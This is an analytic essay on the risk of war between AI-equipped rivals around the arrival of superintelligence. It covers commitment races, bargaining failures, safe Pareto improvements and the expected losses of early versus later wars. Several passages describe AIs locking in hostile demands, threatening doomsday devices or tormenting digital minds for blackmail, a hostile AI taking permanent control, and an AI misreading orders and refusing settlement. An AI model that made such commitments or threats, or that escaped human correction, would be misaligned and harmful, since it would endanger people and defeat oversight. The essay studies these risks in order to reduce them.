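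Ord adds that AI systems that improve themselves would probably speed up the creation of dangers more than the work of reducing them. Larger jumps between models would leave society less time to learn from the problems of moderately powerful ones. Faster progress would also widen the gap between the leader and its rivals. At ten times the current rate, a rival three months behind would be as far behind as one trailing by 30 months today. Such a rapid shift in power can lead to preventive war.

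Rivals may also misjudge how fast the shift is happening. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so foreign governments can see less than METR did unless they have spies in the company. Developers may not notice an important change immediately either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure, so estimates may become less reliable as they become more important.

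Faster AI progress could make the dangerous period longer. Suppose the period would have run from 2032 to 2042 at the old pace. Faster research might bring the start forward by four years, to 2028, but the end by only two, to 2040, because governments would still need time to negotiate and install equipment. The period would then last twelve years instead of ten.

Faster progress would help more if it came mainly in verification and diplomacy. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make binding commitments, although states could also use such commitments for coercion. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for deal-making early and removing bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI. Both steps could shorten the dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against leaving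 every problem to superintelligence, because some problems will arrive before it does, and some agreements, such as those on sharing power, may be possible only beforehand.

A pause in AI development could help or harm, depending on its timing and use. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A pause lengthens the dangerous period if it begins after that period has started, but not if it comes earlier. Each added year may still be safer than a year of racing.

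Suppose the transition takes four years and the risk of conflict is 5 percent a year, for a total of 18.5 percent. Adding a two-year pause with a risk of 2 percent a year raises the total to 22 percent if nothing else changes. If researchers use the pause to improve verification, and this reduces the risk in each of the remaining four years to 3 percent, the total falls to 15 percent. A pause is therefore most valuable when researchers keep working on verification while the most dangerous AI development stops.

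### Fast, medium and slow cases

The dates in the table below are illustrative guesses. The fast case assumes, as Lifland and colleagues do, that AI takes over AI research in 2027. It also assumes that governments adopt verification within a few years, far faster than they carried out the chemical weapons treaty. The medium case assumes superintelligence by about 2030, which Mowshowitz reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects, followed by most of a decade of slower adoption. The slow case combines the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 with the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

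The medium case fits current evidence best, because AI's abilities have recently grown faster than forecasters expected while institutions have changed slowly. The last column gives the yearly risk that would add up to 20 percent over the whole period. The fast case is safer than the medium case only if its yearly risk is less than about two and a half times the medium case's.

| Case | Start date | Frontier date | End date | Length | Yearly risk that adds up to 20% |
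|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 | 4 years | 5.4% |
| **Medium** | 2028 | 2031 | 2038 | 10 years | 2.2% |
| **Slow** | 2032 | 2050 | 2062 | 30 years | 0.7% |

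## Does the danger end once AI systems are superintelligent?

The claim that the risk of conflict is greatest before AI systems become fully superintelligent depends on conflict becoming rare afterward, and Torges doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to prevent it. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to starting one. Torges argues that peace would not have been guaranteed even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had been superintelligent, because some obstacles to a deal have little to do with how well either side bargains.

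### Choosing between two good deals

Game theorists illustrate one of these obstacles with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Anna and Ben want to go to a concert together, but Anna prefers Stravinsky and Ben prefers Bach. Each buys a ticket without knowing what the other has bought. The first number in each pair is Anna's payoff.

| | Ben chooses Bach | Ben chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna chooses Bach** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
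| **Anna chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

Going to either concert together is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Anna can easily see that going alone is a waste, but being brilliant wouldn't help her predict which ticket Ben will buy. Torges calls this a mixed-motive coordination problem, in which two agents have to pick the same efficient deal out of several but prefer different ones.

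Anna and Ben could try to agree on a principle first. Anna would prefer choosing the largest total payoff because it leads to Stravinsky, and Ben would prefer choosing the most equal split because it leads to Bach. If each insists, they both get nothing. The argument over principles therefore has the same payoffs as the argument over concerts, as would an argument over how to choose a principle. Tossing a coin would give Anna 3.5 and Ben 2 on average, but Ben could hold out for a coin weighted toward Bach.

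An agent could avoid conflict by accepting any efficient deal, but its rivals would then offer it the efficient deal that is worst for it. Torges thinks AI systems might therefore be committed to rejecting offers they consider unfair, perhaps because training rewarded this or because they learned it from people. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

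In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs, A and B, follow different but respectable theories of fair division. A values every part of a disputed resource equally, while B's value grows only with the square root of its share. Neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives A 66.7 percent of the resource. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, gives A 61.8 percent. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, A claims 66.7 percent and B claims 38.2 percent. These claims add up to 104.9 percent, so the two could go to war over less than 5 percent of the resource.

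Real rivals might fight briefly and then return to negotiations. Torges replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule this out.

### Different starting beliefs

The other obstacle Torges describes is the prior selection problem. Many priors are reasonable, so agents can start from different ones and disagree as a result, like Dai's two AIs at the safe.

Suppose A threatens to attack unless B gives up 0.2 of a prize. B would lose 0.5 if attacked, so it should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 40 percent likely to be real. B knows that A has made two earlier threats, both real. B might start as though it had seen one real threat and one bluff. Adding A's two earlier threats makes three real threats out of four, or 75 percent, so B gives in. A more sceptical B might start as though it had seen one real threat and nine bluffs. It then counts three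 real threats out of twelve, or 25 percent, and refuses.

Both versions of B reason correctly, but if A expected the trusting version and meets the sceptical one, A must attack or back down. After 20 real threats, the trusting version would put the chance that the next threat is real at 95 percent and the sceptical version at 70 percent, so both would give in. But rivals that can destroy each other are unlikely to experience that many real threats.

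An AI's priors might depend on the random numbers its developers started training with, or on which opponents it happened to face. Two AIs could try to adopt a common prior, but any choice would favor one of them, so they would be in the same position as Anna and Ben.

### Demands that neither side has seen

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni name three more causes of conflict that could outlast the transitional period: commitments agents make before seeing each other's, information too complex to verify, and preferences under which agents lose little from conflict.

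DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives an example of the first cause. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both make these commitments during that delay, they discover too late that their demands add up to 120 percent.

A rational AI might knowingly risk conflict. Suppose two AIs each demand either 60 or 40 percent of a disputed resource. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it asked for. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight and end up with 20 each. An AI then does better on average by demanding 60 if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to demand 40. Both AIs could mistakenly be that confident, and they would then fight.

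Faster verification would help if the AIs acted at random times. If each bound its successor at a random moment in a 30-day negotiation and verification took three days, there would be a 19 percent chance that neither could verify the other's move before making its own. If it took an hour, the chance would be 0.3 percent. But an AI that wants to commit first will act at the start, and so will its rival. Kokotajlo points out that agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing before the others.

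B could avoid a clash by looking at A's commitment and then making a compatible demand, but DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why B might not. A can foresee that a rival who looks first is probably willing to adjust, so A has a reason to demand more from any rival who looked. B could instead commit without looking, using a program that lowers its demand if the two demands clash, but A has the same reason to demand more from such a program. B may prefer to risk a fight, depending on how bad it would be.

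Two AIs that reasoned the same way might each treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, and so both make a fair demand. DiGiovanni doubts that they would be similar enough, because they could share a theory of rational choice and still differ in how they modeled the situation or what evidence they had. DiGiovanni claims only that advanced AIs could fail to coordinate.

### Minds too complex to check and goals that favor war

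Superintelligent inspectors would be far better than people at understanding an AI, but the AIs they inspected would be more complex. Suppose a betrayal could depend on how any two parts of a mind interact. A mind with ten times as many parts has about a hundred times as many pairs, so an inspector that worked ten times as fast would need ten times as long to check them all. Designers could avoid this by building simpler negotiators, or by proving properties of the whole system without checking each pair. So whether verification gets easier depends on what rivals build as well as on how intelligent they are.

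Intelligence helps even less when the two sides have hostile preferences. In the example used to explain Fearon's theory, any split that gave A between 0.45 and 0.75 of the prize was better for both sides than war. Now suppose each side dislikes the other's gains half as much as it likes its own. A will accept no less than 0.55 and B no less than 0.35, so the range shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. If each dislikes the other's gains as much as it likes its own, the range disappears, and no split is better for both sides than war, even if they understand each other perfectly.

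### The argument that superintelligence easily solves the problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't have to commit in a hurry. The post mainly concerns superintelligences so far apart that each can learn about the other only by simulating it. Each agent has to settle its own commitment before it looks at the other's, but it can think for as long as it likes first. Two careful agents should therefore arrive at demands that nearly match.

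The post also describes a way to keep a small mismatch from becoming a disaster. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, and then a further 0.5 percent for every 1 percent by which its own share falls short of 51. They start with 50 percent each and finish with 47. Without the further punishment, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk, because it would get 70 if the other agent asked for only 30, and otherwise it would still keep as much as the other allowed.

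The penalty grows quickly with the mismatch. Under the same rule, if two agents each demanded 60 percent, each would get 20 percent, and if each demanded about 67 percent, they would destroy the whole pie. The method therefore depends on both agents guessing well.

The author's confidence fell to 75 percent the day after posting. Three days later, the author conceded a flaw that might be fatal. Suppose a rival has irrevocably committed to a harsh demand without knowing how others would respond. Giving in is better than a ruinous fight, and the prospect of others giving in can't have encouraged the demand, because the rival didn't know they would. A careful agent would make an exception for such rivals. But that exception gives an advantage to agents that commit early and in ignorance, so the race to commit begins again. The author still thought that the penalties might keep small mismatches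 from escalating.

Even without this flaw, the argument would apply less well to rivals on the same planet. They would observe each other constantly, and in a crisis they might not have unlimited time to think.

### Making a clash less costly

Rivals that cannot rule out incompatible demands might still be able to make them less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a delegate decide whether to demand the desert. By default the delegates back their decisions with armies, so if both demand it, the countries go to war.

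The countries can agree to send their leaders without armies and tell the delegates to treat competing demands as if they were as bad as war. The delegates then have the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. The table shows what the countries actually get.

| What the delegates choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
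| **Only the first demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, their demands clash once in 16 disputes, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. More aggressive delegates would clash more often, and the agreement would help more. The countries don't have to predict what the delegates will do or agree on what is fair, and neither loses bargaining power. But the agreement must bind each country only if it also binds the other, because a country with an army could invade a country without one.

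Some versions of the idea require little insight into a rival's mind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise to disarm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found that payments between the rivals make improvements possible in many more randomly generated games. In one of their examples, promises and payments reduce each side's loss in a clash from 9 to 2 without changing the strategic choice. They also prove that if the players can sell an outsider a contract that pays according to how the game ends, improvements exist in almost every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. This result doesn't cover the two agents that dislike each other's gains as much as they like their own.

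AIs that can read each other's programs could get a similar result with layered commitments. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, AI A demands that a new superintelligence give A's values a 50 percent share, while AI B demands 80 percent for its own and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each can keep its demand but add a second layer, which commits it to fight without doomsday devices if their demands clash and both have this layer. They could also agree to simulate the war and accept the outcome.

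This avoids the weakness of a program that simply lowers its demand after a clash. The second layer applies only if the rival demands no more than it would have otherwise, so a rival that raises its demand to exploit the layer loses the layer's protection.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proved that each agent may have its own reasons to add such a layer. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent gets at least as much as it would from its least favorite efficient deal. In the concert game, this would guarantee Anna 2 and Ben 1, whereas a mismatch would leave both with nothing. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) points out that if two nuclear powers would each rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, this guarantee rules out annihilation.

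The proof doesn't rule out smaller losses, and its assumptions are strong. It assumes that agents choose their commitments independently, that each can see exactly how the other's program would respond to any other program, and that neither expects its own willingness to renegotiate to make the other bargain harder.

### Why AIs might not adopt these improvements

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help, but does not think this is close to certain.

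Making clashes less destructive could encourage larger demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. An AI that would have demanded 50 percent if a clash meant war might demand 60 percent if it meant only a simulated war. Its rival will foresee this and may refuse to accept a simulated war unless it can verify that the AI would have made the same demand if a clash meant real war. Rivals might also insist on different alternatives to war. One might accept only a lottery that matches the odds of winning a war, while the other accepts only a fair coin toss. The 2024 proof gives conditions under which agents avoid this problem, but researchers don't know how well those conditions would hold in practice.

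Early AIs or their developers could also rule out the best options by accident. One kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten something harmless. For example, Red, the paperclip maker, could build a successor that dislikes a pattern of lights slightly more than losing its factories. A rival's best threat would then be to display the pattern, and carrying it out would destroy nothing Red originally cared about.

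Developers might sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human. The order of decisions may also matter. An agent that chooses its demands after adopting a surrogate goal still has something to lose from threats, so it has more reason to be moderate than an agent that chooses its demands beforehand, knowing that future threats will be harmless.

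The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. Its researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

### Which risks fall with intelligence?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, questions the common expectation that superintelligent agents will solve bargaining because they would solve so many other problems. Beating a human at Go gets easier as an AI improves, but beating a copy of itself does not. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, because smarter agents find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more for themselves.

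In a comment on Soto's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should never need to avoid learning something, unless another agent accepts a loss to punish it for doing so. Yudkowsky and DiGiovanni disagree about what happens when B looks at A's commitment. If A would lose by demanding more from a rival that looked, B can look safely, and agents have much less reason to rush to commit first. In DiGiovanni's example, A expects to gain by demanding more, because it thinks a rival that looked will probably give in. Which of them is right depends on what A and B believe about each other, and intelligence alone does not determine that.

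Greater intelligence should sharply reduce the risk from poor forecasts of military strength, slow verification and badly designed commitments. It helps much less with disagreements over fairness, different priors or hostile goals. Its largest benefit may be reducing the damage when demands clash. Suppose superintelligent rivals hold one major negotiation a year, with a 2 percent chance each time that their demands are incompatible. If safe Pareto improvements prevented war in 95 percent of those clashes, the risk of war would be 0.1 percent a year, or 18 percent over 200 years. If they prevented it in 99.5 percent, the risk over 200 years would be 2 percent.

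The total risk also depends on the number of negotiations. If the first one ended in a merger, no rivals would remain, and the 2 percent risk would occur only once. This is the best reason to expect the later danger to be brief, although new rivals could still emerge, and the agents might know little about each other when they first negotiated.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, despite finding the usual arguments for this unconvincing. That seems reasonable, but it depends partly on what happens before superintelligence. If a system built in 2029 locked in a demand that its successors could not withdraw, the demand might cause a war as late as 2060, even though both sides understood how to avoid it.

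## How much damage could an early conflict do, compared with a later one?

A later war could matter more than an early one even if it were much less likely. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic conflict is 20 percent before superintelligence and 2 percent afterwards. The expected damage would still be greater in the later period if a later war destroyed more than ten times as much as an early one. An early war could be anything from a regional nuclear exchange to something close to extinction, so the comparison depends heavily on how severe one expects it to be and how well people could recover.

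### What an early war could destroy

A nuclear war would need no new technology. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes four scenarios for researchers to model, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than today's arsenals contain. The National Academies also consider it more likely that a country would fire about half its warheads than all of them, as some older studies assumed.

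Direct deaths from a nuclear war could reach tens to hundreds of millions, according to earlier research summarized in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026). Famine could kill many more. The same paper cites a 2022 projection by Toon and colleagues that between 260 million and 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a war. The range is wide because the result depends on how much soot the fires produce and how countries share the remaining food.

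Burning cities would cool the planet if their soot rose above the rain clouds, where it could block sunlight for years. Scientists mostly agree on this but not on how much soot would rise that high. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the question in 2027. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely if AI and robots expanded industry enough for countries to build vastly more warheads. The damage from a nuclear war could therefore grow during the transitional period.

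In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), Nick Ritchie argues that even a small nuclear exchange could do great harm far from the explosions by setting off failures in food, water, energy and finance, because these systems depend closely on one another and have little spare capacity. Cyberattacks on power grids might start a similar chain of failures without nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. Most blackouts are temporary, but an attack that destroyed large transformers could cause a much longer one, since replacing a transformer can take more than a year.

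An engineered pandemic could kill more people than either. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth if the world had not prepared. Stockpiles of protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air would reduce the toll. A state at war would have little use for a disease that also killed its own citizens, but an AI with no human population to protect would lack that restraint.

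MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person alive would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Building and controlling that many drones would be much harder than storing them, but a drone swarm is currently much cheaper to build than to defend against.

Automated escalation would make any of these wars harder to stop. Suppose two AI systems answer each other's cyberattacks every ten minutes, and each attack is one and a half times as large as the last. After two hours, the attacks would be about 130 times as large as the first. If officials had to approve each response and took a day to do so, the same escalation would take twelve days, giving the two sides time to talk.

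### Extinction and recovery

Most of these wars would leave survivors. A 2025 report by the research organization RAND, quoted in The Sociable, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. It concluded that none of them would plausibly cause human extinction unless someone intended it, and that even a deliberate attempt would face major obstacles. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once, because if it took permanent control, it could kill the survivors whenever it chose. A war with a modest death toll could therefore be worse than a nuclear war if it left a hostile AI in control.

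Forecasts of extinction vary widely. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a commission organized by the medical journal *The Lancet* found a "non-zero" risk of extinction this century from both nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. The commission relied on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 0.4 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and AI specialists gave it 3 percent. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. These forecasts cover extinction from AI by any route, and war between AI-equipped rivals accounts for only part of that risk. The tournament also took place before most of the recent progress in AI.

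Survivors might recover faster than the famine projections suggest. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines what would happen if all farming stopped at once and could not restart. Some countries might be able to produce enough edible microbes and chemically synthesized food to feed everyone before their stored food ran out. The United States would need about 16 percent of its annual natural gas production, 6 percent of its annual electricity consumption and $530 billion worth of new factories. According to the paper, several key findings are uncertain, and there might not be enough time if the disaster struck when stores were low. A war fought partly against infrastructure might also leave a country short of the gas, electricity and skilled workers that the factories would need.

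### What a later war could destroy

A civilization of superintelligent systems could have vastly more to lose than ours does today. People now use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing 0.1 percent of the Sun's output in space, and turning a tenth of it into useful work, would increase the energy supply more than a billionfold. If each digital mind used as much energy as the average person does today, that supply could support a billion times as many minds as there are people now.

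A war after civilization had spread across the Solar System wouldn't necessarily destroy a larger share of what existed than an earlier war would. Such a civilization would be harder to wipe out than one on a single planet, and its members might limit the damage by simulating wars instead of fighting them. But its weapons would also be far more powerful, and the war might decide who controlled everything beyond the Solar System.

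An early war could also prevent this later civilization from ever existing. A comparison of the two wars should therefore include everything that each would prevent, not just the 8 billion people alive in the early period and the billion times as many minds in the later one. If human extinction left nothing of value behind, an early war that caused it would do as much damage as a later war that destroyed everything.

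### Comparing the expected losses

One way to compare the two wars is to measure the damage from each as a share of the future's potential value. The table uses the 20 percent and 2 percent chances from above, with invented losses.

| Loss from an early war | Loss from a later war | Expected early loss | Expected later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 6% | 60% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
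| 30% | 60% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 200% | 0.4% | 4% |

In the first row, the later war would destroy 30 times as much as the early one, so its expected loss is three times as large. In the second row, it would destroy ten times as much, so the expected losses are equal. If no war can destroy more than 100 percent of the future's value, the later period's expected loss can't exceed 2 percent. The early period would then have the larger expected loss if an early war destroyed more than 10 percent of that value, however large the later civilization might become.

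The last row exceeds that limit. A loss of 200 percent means the war leaves a future as bad as the best one would have been good, which is worse than a future with nobody in it. People who focus on preventing extreme suffering take this possibility seriously. For example, an AI might threaten to create and torment huge numbers of digital minds unless its rival gave in, and then carry out the threat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a possible legal right for digital people not to be tortured, especially for blackmail.

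A later civilization could be so large that even rare cruelty would harm an enormous number of minds. If there were a billion times as many digital minds as there are people today, and a war made one in a million of them suffer terribly, the victims would number 8 trillion, a thousand times the present human population. Even if such a war were only a tenth as likely as an early war that harmed everyone alive, its expected number of victims would be 100 times as large. However, nobody knows whether digital minds could suffer. If there were only a 1 percent chance that they could, the two expected totals would be about equal. The result depends entirely on invented figures, so it is weak grounds for ignoring an early war.

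People who mainly want everyone alive today to survive would compare deaths instead. A later war could kill at most the 8 billion people now alive, so a 2 percent chance of it means at most 160 million expected deaths. An early war with a 20 percent chance would match this if it killed 800 million. A regional nuclear war might kill fewer, but a large one followed by famine could kill several times as many. If the later war were decades away, many people alive today would already have died of other causes, so the early war would matter even more by this measure.

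Official assessments often have a similar focus. The Lancet commission counts years of healthy life lost between 2025 and 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. People lost roughly 500 million healthy years to COVID-19. A war that killed 1 billion people who each had 40 healthy years left would destroy 40 billion, or 80 times as many. Such a measure works well for setting health policy, but it leaves out the centuries after 2100, when a later war, or the lasting effects of an early one, could do most of their damage.

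### How an early war could harm the later world

An early war that killed relatively few people could still do great damage if it led to lock-in, for example of a flawed AI design. During a war, a government might put its most capable AI in charge of its weapons, even though no rival could inspect it or trust its promises. If that AI then designed successors of the same kind and the government came to depend on them, rivals could remain unable to inspect or trust its AI long after better designs were available. Private information and commitment problems would then continue to cause wars between systems otherwise intelligent enough to avoid them.

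War could also change what people want. An AI adviser might sincerely try to serve a government and still make its leaders more hostile, for instance by reporting every threat from a rival but few signs of restraint. Leaders who at first wanted only security might come to want the rival to suffer. If they gave that goal to later AI systems, the systems would faithfully pursue an aim the leaders would have rejected before the war. Such hostility would also make later settlements harder to reach.

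The way developers train AI systems for war could have a similar effect. If they repeatedly keep whichever of two competing systems scores higher, a system can succeed by lowering its rival's score instead of raising its own. This training could give systems a goal of harming their opponents even when they gain nothing from it. Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding each system for its own results, even if they don't know exactly what goals it is learning.

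A catastrophe could also kill the people who would have corrected an AI's mistakes. An AI that is unsure what its owners want should ask them before doing anything irreversible. But suppose a president tells an AI never to give up an island, meaning this as an opening position in negotiations, and then dies in the first attack along with everyone else who knew that. The AI might refuse any settlement that gave up the island, because it would be trying to do what the president wanted and nobody would be left to tell it that it had misunderstood.

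Such mistakes could last far longer with AI than they have in the past. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, lists foreign intervention, internal rebellion, and aging and death among past sources of instability. An AI need not age, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. They also warn that AI could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it.

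Even a modest chance of lock-in could change which period has the greater expected damage. In the first row of the table, an early war destroys 2 percent of the future's value. If one in ten such wars also locked in a mistake that destroyed another 50 percent, the average loss from an early war would rise to 7 percent. The expected loss in the early period would then rise from 0.4 to 1.4 percent, slightly more than the 1.2 percent from later conflict.

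Nobody knows whether one in ten is realistic. More capable systems may be able to undo many early mistakes, and a government that survives a war can retire the AI that fought it. But even if early wars rarely cause lock-in, it could still account for most of the expected damage.

### Could a small crisis make the world safer?

An early crisis that frightened governments without killing many people could also do some good, by leading them to build institutions that prevented a much worse war. The National Academies describe something similar during the Cold War, when growing fear of nuclear war encouraged diplomatic efforts to limit nuclear weapons, restrict their testing and keep more countries from acquiring them.

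The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a good test of the idea. During the crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline, which they used during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

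The Cuban missile crisis probably helped bring about both the hotline and the test ban treaty, but negotiations on a test ban had already begun in 1958. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The hotline helped leaders explain what they were doing, but it could not bind them to do anything. So the crisis led quickly to better communication and to a limit on testing that each side could check from a distance, but not to the kind of verified, binding agreement that would end the transitional period.

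It also did not stop the arms race. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 3,300 nuclear warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. According to Ross, later arms reduction treaties and the end of the Cold War greatly reduced the risk of a large nuclear war, but essentially all nuclear-armed states are now modernizing or expanding their arsenals.

Governments might have less time to learn from a crisis between AI-equipped rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on a hotline, and rapid AI progress could upset the balance of power before governments finished a similar agreement. Governments might also respond to a crisis by relying more heavily on automated weapons, especially if each concluded that it had nearly lost because its people had reacted too slowly.

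Whether a crisis would do more good than harm depends on how likely it is to become a war. Suppose an early war would reduce the future's value by 7 percent on average, as in the lock-in example, and a crisis that ended peacefully would halve the 1.2 percent expected loss from later conflict. The crisis would then do more good than harm only if its chance of becoming a war were below about 8 percent. If a peaceful end also halved the 1.4 percent expected loss from early conflict, the limit would rise to about 16 percent. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

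Governments can learn from simulations, minor accidents and other countries' mistakes at much lower risk than from an early conflict. The United States and China, for example, announced their planned channel for AI incidents after an ordinary summit.
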